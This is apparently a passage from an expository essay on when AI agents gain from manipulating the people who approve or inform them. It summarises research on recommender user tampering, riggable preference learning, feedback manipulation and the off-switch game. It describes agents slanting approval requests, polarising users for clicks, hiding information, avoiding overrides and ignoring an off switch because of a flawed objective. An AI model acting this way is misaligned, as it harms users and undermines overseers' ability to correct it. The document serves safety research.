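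In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately use approval as a training signal. Their method rewards each action immediately, partly for its direct result and partly for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The agent earns nothing for what actually happens later. They prove that an agent trained this way has a control incentive on its current reward, including the approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them. If Dana were the overseer, the assistant would gain nothing by spending months making her more willing to agree.

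The agent could still gain by slanting the request its overseer is considering. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

A company can use the same yes as both permission and training data. If it records Dana's approvals and trains the next version of the assistant on them, a slanted request gets today's booking approved, and the next version learns that such requests work. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people also approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline.

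### Does a gate only block?

A gate takes options away from an agent, but it can still give the agent a motive to secure permission if the agent's score depends on something behind the gate. If the assistant earned points only for listing hotel prices accurately, it would have no such motive, because its score would be the same whether or not Dana granted permission.

The objection fails when the score counts bookings. Without a gate, the assistant would book without needing Dana's approval, so it would have no reason to influence her belief. With the gate, bookings depend on what she believes, so the assistant gains from influencing it. This is a case of Yudkowsky's point that influencing people becomes useful whenever achieving a goal depends on them. Removing the gate would leave Dana no better off than if the assistant manipulated her into approving everything, because every booking would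 go through either way.

A more technical objection is that a builder could weaken the motive by choosing the right learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor or safety constraint can override. Some common algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, so agents trained with them have no incentive to get around interventions. Algorithms that search directly for the highest total reward take interventions into account, and agents trained with them can learn to avoid being overridden.

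Using an algorithm that ignores overrides probably wouldn't stop Dana's assistant from learning which requests get a yes. Langlois and Everitt note that even these algorithms learn to account for an intervention when the training setup treats it as part of how the environment responds. The assistant's action is the request, which nobody overrides, and Dana's yes or no is the environment's response to it.

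## Why an agent that learns preferences gains from changing them

The preference-inferring version of Dana's assistant never asks for permission, so it has no request to slant. Its score depends on how well its bookings match what it has learned about her. Besides finding better trips, it can raise that score in two ways. It can change what Dana likes, if its objective follows her new tastes. It can also leave her tastes unchanged and influence the evidence it learns from, so that it infers preferences that are easier to satisfy than her real ones.

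A preference that the assistant has changed and one that it has misread could leave the same record of choices. Suppose that after a year Dana keeps picking the hotel chain that is easiest for the assistant to book. She may have come to like the chain, or her preference may not have changed and the assistant may have misread it after showing her little else.

### From a recommendation to a later reward

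Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) diagrammed the first route in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They studied recommenders that keep a record of each user's recent behavior, such as clicks by topic, and earn a reward when the user clicks a recommendation. In their simplest diagram, the current record and the recommendation determine the next record, and the reward depends on how the record changes.

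This diagram leaves out the user's hidden preferences. In a thought experiment, Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on a fourth article, about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's preferences, with an arrow from the previous recommendation and another to the next record.

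Those arrows create a path like the one through opinions in Carey's recommender:

recommendation → later hidden preferences → later clicks → later reward

This path makes user tampering possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if and only if, at some step, the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences, meaning that it can affect them and some way of doing so would raise its expected reward. This definition is stricter than the path test, but a recommender can meet it without having learned to tamper, so they separately define a trained system that exploits the opportunity.

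The recommender can do this without a model of anyone's preferences. It only has to learn, by trial and error, that certain early recommendations tend to be followed by more clicks.

User tampering differs from reward-function tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its reward is calculated, for example by editing the code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. A recommender that earns one point per click can leave that rule unchanged and change the user instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most fixes for reward-function tampering therefore don't work for user tampering. Those fixes assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what the agent observes next, but a recommender can only learn a user's preferences if they affect what it observes.

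### The 2023 simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find this path. In each episode, the recommender made 30 recommendations to one simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned 1 point per click and gave later clicks almost the same weight as early ones.

The users were of five types: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong-left user initially clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The centrist clicked on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the probability capped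 at 0.75. The researchers based this simplified rule on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

A rough calculation shows how tampering could increase clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts shown first would get only 0.7 clicks in total, but they would raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 0.75 limit. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

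The recommender learned by Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks at the time. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, by which time the users had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, because the polarization rule didn't apply to centrists and so the strategy offered no gain. The same three phases appeared with four users who weren't included in training.

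Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. They concluded that the algorithm settled on tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the simpler recommender also polarized its users. Its ten random posts included about three from the opposing side, which accidentally polarized users and increased its reward.

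The 2023 simulation showed that a standard algorithm could find a tampering policy from clicks alone, with no instruction to influence anyone. It does not show how easily real people change, because the researchers wrote the polarization rule themselves. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas large commercial systems use less predictable versions.

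Later models used different assumptions about how people change. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), users drift toward whatever the system shows them, and a system that explores less and relies more on what has already worked can polarize them. Because that algorithm treats preferences as fixed, it shifts them as a side effect and not as a strategy. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate film viewers. When the recommender offered only action and horror, these viewers came to rate those genres more highly, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. Evidence from real users is less clear. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large experiments on recommenders have reached opposite conclusions. Recommendations surely affect preferences, but the size of the effect on any given platform is still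 in dispute.

### A model in which preferences can change

A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. Because the reward function is fixed, the model doesn't represent a person who judges the same action differently in March and in June. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, which adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's action can affect both the next θ and the next state of the world.

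In their main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out in a natural state. Seeing conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing he goes back to his natural state. Bob rates the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
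| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Now suppose the system's objective adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, so that whoever Bob is at each step judges that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use something close to it. The first conspiracy theory costs the system 100 points, and each later one earns 100:

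| Steps that count | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system scores higher on its objective by influencing Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Over ten steps, natural Bob would score the same sequence of conspiracy theories at −1,000, because he doesn't want to see them even if he becomes someone who does. But the system's objective counts his opinion only at the first step.

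The example fits a general pattern. If changing someone's preferences lowers the agent's score by *c* in total and then raises it by *g* at every later step, the agent gains overall once there are more than *c*/*g* later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the person can change only once and can't change back. In those cases, if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the agent always has an incentive to cause the change when the horizon is long enough.

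Suppose Dana rates the assistant's trips 7 out of 10 on average. The assistant could instead book her into its preferred chain for six trips that she rates 4, after which she gets used to the chain and rates every trip 8. This would lower the assistant's total rating by 4 points over 20 trips but raise it by 16 over 40.

A longer horizon can also weaken the incentive to manipulate. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but erodes users' trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it, while one that optimizes for engagement over the following months may not.

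If Bob's ratings are right, he will be more satisfied overall as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that using this to justify changing him assumes we can add up satisfaction over time and compare the ratings of a person's different selves. We might try to protect natural Bob by letting him object more strongly, but with ten steps his rating of −100 would have to drop below −800, and with 100 steps, below −8,900. Influenced Bob could respond by inflating his own ratings, and the escalation would never end.

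A rule that the system should always leave people's preferences alone fails too. Carroll and colleagues apply the numbers from Bob's case to a personal-training assistant whose user, Diana, is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want a nudge to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical. So a formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can't give the right answer in both. Researchers have proposed other objectives, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, but any such rule still requires someone to judge which changes are acceptable.

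### Steering the evidence when preferences stay fixed

The second route exists even if the assistant can't change what Dana likes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their goal while acting on it. Such an agent has a learning rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and seen. The agent aims for a high score on whichever reward function it ends up learning. If its actions affect which one it learns, it can gain by steering toward one that is easy to score well on.

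Their running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child can earn a reward of 10, and if it is "doctor", only 1. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
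| Both will say the same, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects, on average, to learn. In the bottom row, the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother and earns 10.

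The child will do this even when there is a penalty. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whatever the career, then by the banker standard asking her earns 9 and asking the father earns 10. By the doctor standard, asking her earns 0 and asking him earns 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child still asks its mother, because asking her leads to the banker standard and earns 9, while asking him leads to the doctor standard and earns 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

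A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same under every policy. The agent can't push this average in a chosen direction, but it can still gain by changing which reward function it learns in each case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two reward functions. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

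An *uninfluenceable* process closes this gap too. Its reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't affect, and the agent's observations merely reveal those facts. In symbols,

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history),

where the sum runs over all the worlds the agent considers possible. The top row of the table meets this condition, because the parents already agree and either one can reveal the answer. The middle row doesn't. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of whichever answer it asks for, so it isn't learning any single fact.

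An agent can also steer what it learns by not asking. In one of the experiments, a simulated agent could walk to some money, to a stethoscope, or to either parent for career advice. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning rule treated banker and doctor as equally likely until it asked. It learned to skip the question and take the money. It valued this at 4.9 because it gave the banker reward half the weight. By the correct standard it earned −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Similarly, Dana's assistant could avoid asking whether she minds early flights if it expects her to say yes and early flights are easier to book.

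Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is awkward for designers, who often have an agent learn preferences partly so that they can correct it later.

### Why a correct learner doesn't bias its own evidence

The child and the simulated agent go wrong because they treat an answer as conclusive, however they obtained it. A Bayesian learner starts with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them according to how likely the evidence would be under each possible preference. A correct update also accounts for how the learner obtained the evidence.

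Suppose Dana has a fixed preference for either chain hotels or independent ones, and the assistant initially thinks each is equally likely. A chain hotel is worth 10 to her if she prefers chains, an independent one is worth 6 if she prefers independents, and a mismatch is worth 0. The assistant can ask her a neutral question or a leading one, such as "Shall I stick with the reliable chains?" Half of the people who prefer independents answer "chain" to a mildly leading question, and everybody answers "chain" to a strongly leading one.

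| Question | Chance she says "chain" | Score if the assistant takes her answer at face value | What the trip is really worth to her, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Mildly leading | 75% | 9 | 6.5 |
| Strongly leading | 100% | 10 | 5 |

An assistant scored on her answers gains by asking her a leading question, because it looks more successful the more often she says "chain". If an assistant instead aims to maximize the trip's real value to her and does Bayesian updating correctly, the last column shows its expected score, so it asks the neutral question.

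The Bayesian assistant can't even expect to shift its own beliefs toward chains. After the mildly leading question, the answer "chain" raises the probability that she prefers chains from 1/2 to just 2/3, since the wording alone leads some people to give that answer. The answer "independent" lowers it to 0. Weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, the average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, the starting value. Averaged over the possible answers to any question, a correct learner's belief after the answer equals its belief before it.

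The agent also can't gain from losing information. After asking a neutral question, it could imitate the mildly leading one by randomly changing half of the "independent" answers to "chain" and booking accordingly, so the neutral question can't leave it worse off. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding rule for causal diagrams. If every path from a piece of evidence to the agent's score passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative.

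This strong result depends on several assumptions. Dana's preference must be fixed, or the assistant can gain by changing it. The assistant's score must depend on her real preference, not on her answers, her ratings or the assistant's estimate. That is hard to arrange in training because nobody can observe her real preference directly, so the developer has to use a measurement that the assistant may be able to influence.

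The assistant must also correctly model how Dana's preference and its own actions produce the evidence. If it doesn't know that a question is leading, it will believe the answer, and it may then prefer such questions because the answers seem favorable. Existing methods often get this model wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that they usually assume people already act almost optimally, which is false for a user who is still finding out which films they like. Dana may pick chain hotels only because she has never tried a good independent one.

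A mistaken model of what users want can do damage even when the agent has no incentive to manipulate them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed what users did, and the platform remained more engaging after it ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from the changed behavior as if it showed what users wanted.

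Even when all the assumptions hold, the assistant has a reason to make Dana's evidence about her preferences more informative. It might ask her one clear question or test her with a dozen odd hotels.

### When the evidence trains someone else's assistant

The rule from Everitt and colleagues also assumes that the evidence affects the agent's score only through the agent's own actions. It no longer applies if the evidence guides somebody else's assistant. Suppose a hotel chain has a sales agent that earns a commission on every booking. If it misleads Dana into choosing the chain once, her assistant may conclude that she likes chains and book them for the next year. Dana's tastes haven't changed and her own assistant has no wish to deceive her, but the sales agent has gained a year of commissions by distorting one choice:

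sales agent's message → Dana's choice → her assistant's estimate → later bookings → commission

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, introduced this problem with a game about vaccines. Two teams each consist of a person and an AI agent that has to learn the person's preferences. There are two types of vaccine, and a number θ between 0 and 1 says how much weight a person gives to the first. The reward for that person's team is

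θ × (vaccines of type one) + (1 − θ) × (vaccines of type two).

The two people say which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One team's agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's person does best by giving in and withholding their real preference, so their own assistant never learns it. In Ward's 2022 post of the same title, an informal account of this work, the agent instead poisons the person, which also keeps the assistant from learning the preference. Ward counts as manipulation any influence on a person's actions that leaves them worse off. The threat is coercion by the definitions used here, but a lie that changed the person's answer would have the same effect on what the assistant learns.

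When a person is manipulated, their assistant may be unable to work out what they want. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and chooses that behavior regardless of the person's preferences, then the behavior reveals nothing about those preferences. An observer who can't tell whether the manipulation has happened faces the same problem, even if it hasn't. In practice a manipulator will rarely have such complete control, so the assistant will usually lose only part of the information.

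Ward and colleagues propose that each agent assume all the people involved want similar things. The agent can then learn about its own person's preferences from what the other team's person says, so it gains by listening. In the vaccine game, this works if the agent assumes that the two values of θ differ by at most 1/18. Fifty vaccines of each type are worth 50 to anyone, while 90 of type one are worth 90 × θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, or 1/18 above one half. If the two people prefer different types but their values of θ are that close, neither preference is strong enough to justify making 90 of one type. The agent can therefore learn from an honest disagreement that 50 of each is better for its own team too, and it would lose that information by making threats.

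In a comment on Ward's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is temporary at best. Once the agent has learned all it can about its own reward, it no longer needs the other person's honest answer and can start manipulating. Shah was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward had raised both problems in the post and was unsure about endorsing the assumption, but still thought it was the right type of solution. The assumption wouldn't help Dana anyway, because the hotel chain's sales agent already knows that it earns a commission on each booking and has nothing to learn from her honest choice.

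## Agents whose goal is the person's own benefit

An assistant scored on Dana's own benefit, unlike the hotel chain's sales agent, has something to learn from her honest choice. Suppose it still has to ask before each large booking, and its score is the booking's real value to her. In the same illustrative figures as before, that value is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the assistant can't tell which kind of booking it has found.

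| What the assistant does | Its expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Books without asking | −2 |
| Drops the proposal | 0 |
| Asks, and Dana is well informed | 6 |
| Slants the request so that she always says yes | −2 |

An assistant that scored 10 for every completed booking would gain 4 points by forcing a yes, but this one loses 8.

Dana's belief still passes the path test, but the assistant now scores best when that belief is true. So whether an agent gains from manipulation depends on what its score measures, as well as on whether it asks permission or infers preferences.

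### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal model. A robot is considering an action that has value U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's payoff. The same model covers a request for permission, with Dana's refusal in place of the switch.

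The value of asking, written Δ, is what the robot expects from waiting minus the best it can do alone:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. A rational human allows exactly the actions that are good for her. In that case Δ is the smaller of two numbers, the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. For Dana these are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so asking is worth 6 more than the assistant's best alternative, which is to drop the proposal. Δ is never negative with a rational human, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A refusal costs the robot nothing, because she refuses only what would have hurt her.

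The result holds only if the robot is unsure of U and Dana's answer depends on U. If the robot were certain, it would learn nothing from her answer, and any chance that she might make a mistake would make asking worse than deciding alone. If she said yes to half of all proposals at random, asking would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

The off-switch game is a small *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. Only the person knows the part that describes her goal, so the assistant has to learn it from what she does. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*, this setup removes the incentive to deceive that comes with training on human feedback, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on the feedback.

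*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such an assistant exposes its own failures. The assistant tries to install software on a remote machine, which works half the time. The user can then run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If the assistant leaves the error log off, the user does best not to run the experiment and gets 0. If it switches the log on before installing, she runs the experiment only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore gains by showing an error message that an assistant trained on her approval could gain by hiding.

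### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that Dana gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*,

which beats doing nothing only while *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. That leaves a lot of room for error, but the room shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Chance that the booking is good | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Asking is better while *e* is below |
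| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 (drop it) | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 (book it) | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 (book it) | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

In the 95% row, the assistant again has a reason to manipulate. If it can't book without permission, forcing a yes gets the same result as booking alone would. Suppose Dana errs 20% of the time. An honest request is then worth 7.4 points and a forced yes 8.5, so the assistant gains 1.1 points by overriding her judgment, and on average so does she. It would gain more by explaining the choice more clearly if that cut her error rate to 5%, because an honest request would then be worth about 9. An assistant with this objective therefore prefers explaining to manipulating only if explaining reduces her errors enough.

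Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. To model adults, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random answers. With β = 5, Dana would approve 88% of her good bookings and only 2% of the bad ones, since a bad one costs her twice what a good one gains her. Asking would then be worth about 5.1. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of asking becomes

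Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her answer responds to the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) say that these assumptions about beliefs and errors are often unnatural, and they drop both. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case. For Dana, asking is worth 6*a* − 8*b*, where *a* is her chance of approving a good booking and *b* her chance of approving a bad one.

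The two errors need to be separated because people who supervise agents tend to approve too much. In the Anthropic study of paid testers, 86.4% failed to reject a clearly dangerous command, although a model in which errors fall as the stakes rise would predict few mistakes for such a command. If Dana approved every good booking and 86.4% of the bad ones, asking would be worth 6 − 6.9 = −0.9, and an assistant that cared about her benefit should drop the proposal without asking. If she refused every bad booking and half of the good ones, asking would still be worth 3.

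A designer might try to keep the assistant asking by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In the 95% case, an assistant that always asked Dana would lose 1.1 points per booking if Dana erred 20% of the time. Control may be worth that loss, but someone has to decide whether to accept it.

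The confidence can also come from sources other than Dana. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the absence of other sources as a further condition on the result, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. An assistant that reads a year of Dana's email could move from the first row of the table to the last without asking her anything.

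### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human has all the information the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that an agent may skip asking even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its objective.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

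| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1, modern code yields 0 or +5, and the average is 7/4. The agent risks little by running legacy code without asking, and when it does ask, the user knows that the code is modern.

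Giving the human more information seems an obvious way to make the agent ask more often, and it can do the opposite. Garber and colleagues change the example so that there are three equally likely versions and two types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the agent to always ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, always asking yields 7/6. The best plan then yields 4/3, and it is for the agent to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. With her extra information, the pair can avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if the agent stops asking about code A.

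Always asking is among the best policies if the human knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell her everything it has observed. This is not guaranteed if the agent can tell her only part of what it has observed. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the agent can send changes its behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about, so an agent that skips the question only when this raises the human's payoff is not necessarily doing its job. Dana may want a say in her own travel even when the assistant would have chosen correctly, and a payoff based only on the value of trips doesn't include that.

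### Hiding things for the person's benefit

Skipping a question doesn't change what the person sees of the world. Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant that perfectly shares the person's goal would ever interfere with what she sees, which they define as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. They found three reasons it might.

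An assistant may interfere with what a user sees in order to pass on something it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of ten versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She can see which versions are available but not which will work with her other software. The assistant knows which will work but can only hide entries, so it hides the incompatible ones. Although each deletion removes information, if the user knows the rule behind the deletions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by each action, at least one optimal policy never interferes. They also prove that the assistant has no need to hide anything if it can freely tell the user what it knows.

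The assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what she wants. Suppose she picks between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips for her. By making one of the first two look like a graphics machine, it can learn from her choice which kind she prefers. The false label deceives her, even though what the assistant learns helps her later. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if she can state her preference. Emmons and colleagues have in mind cases with so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden, but an assistant that can ask Dana one general question has little justification for giving her a fake choice.

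Finally, less detail can prevent mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal odds. The full manual shows which setting is right and how much it is worth, while a short summary shows only which is right. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose less reliably when the options are close in value. With the summary, the user compares an expected value of 4 with 0, picks correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The gain from the summary is tiny and depends on a particular model of human error.

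A simulation shows that an assistant can make a person worse off by hiding options from her. She chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. She can see one attribute of every product. The assistant can see the other attribute of some products, and it can block products from her view. When it saw nothing that she didn't, each product it blocked made her worse off. When it knew the second attribute of two products, some blocking helped, but blocking more also lost information that only she could use. Blocking four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her, was best only when her own choices were close to random.

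Interference helps the person when the assistant knows something useful that it can't easily say, or when it removes detail that would have confused her more than informed her. In both cases, the assistant must be right about what she wants. A list without the hotels Dana's company won't pay for is helpful if she knows about the filter. Leaving the cancellation terms out of a request is harder to defend, because the assistant could summarize them in one line. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose interference when it happens and let users override it.

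### Letting the person correct the assistant

Even an assistant with the right objective can misread a rational user so badly that nothing she does will correct the mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. Their example also applies to Dana.

Suppose a person is planning a two-night trip. She picks the first hotel and the assistant picks the second. She wants either two chain hotels or one chain and one independent hotel in either order, and the assistant initially gives a 20% probability to her wanting two chain hotels. She picks a chain hotel. A *literal* assistant interprets her choice as if she were booking both nights herself. It assumes that someone who wants two chain hotels would always start with one, and that someone who wants a mix would do so half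 the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants two chain hotels rises from 1/5 to only 1/3, so the assistant books an independent hotel for the second night. If she had started with an independent hotel, it would have booked a chain hotel, so she gets a mix either way.

More generally, if the assistant starts with probability *b* that she wants two chain hotels, seeing her pick one raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). The new probability stays below one half whenever *b* is below 1/3, however rational the assistant takes her to be.

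A *pragmatic* assistant assumes that she chose with its reaction in mind. If she had wanted a mix, she would have started with the independent hotel, because nobody who wants two chain hotels would do that. Her choice of the chain therefore shows the assistant that she wants the chain twice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that an assistant reasoning this way identifies a perfectly rational person's goal in one step, from any starting belief. The result holds in what they call action-separable games, where every possible goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by taking it. The computation takes no longer than planning for a known goal.

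In the off-switch game, the human's yes or no has an obvious meaning, but a preference-inferring agent has to interpret ordinary choices, and how it interprets them determines whether the person can correct it at all. The guarantee is narrow. The test was a small simulated building task, and many real goals have no unambiguous signal that a person can send without giving something up. Dana might want a mix and still start with the chain because it is near the airport, and the pragmatic assistant would then confidently book the wrong hotel. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that pragmatic robots react more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the result even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

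### Can anyone train such an agent?

Nobody knows how to train an agent to have exactly this goal, because training has to rely on substitutes for Dana's benefit, such as her ratings.

Small errors in the objective can undo the result. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. Overall, the −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could ever gain from the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey points out that an off switch is meant for cases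 in which the designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that requires an error-free objective can't replace it.

Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the switch in a small module that engineers can verify. In the example, the human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. The remedy fails if the robot can bypass the switch.

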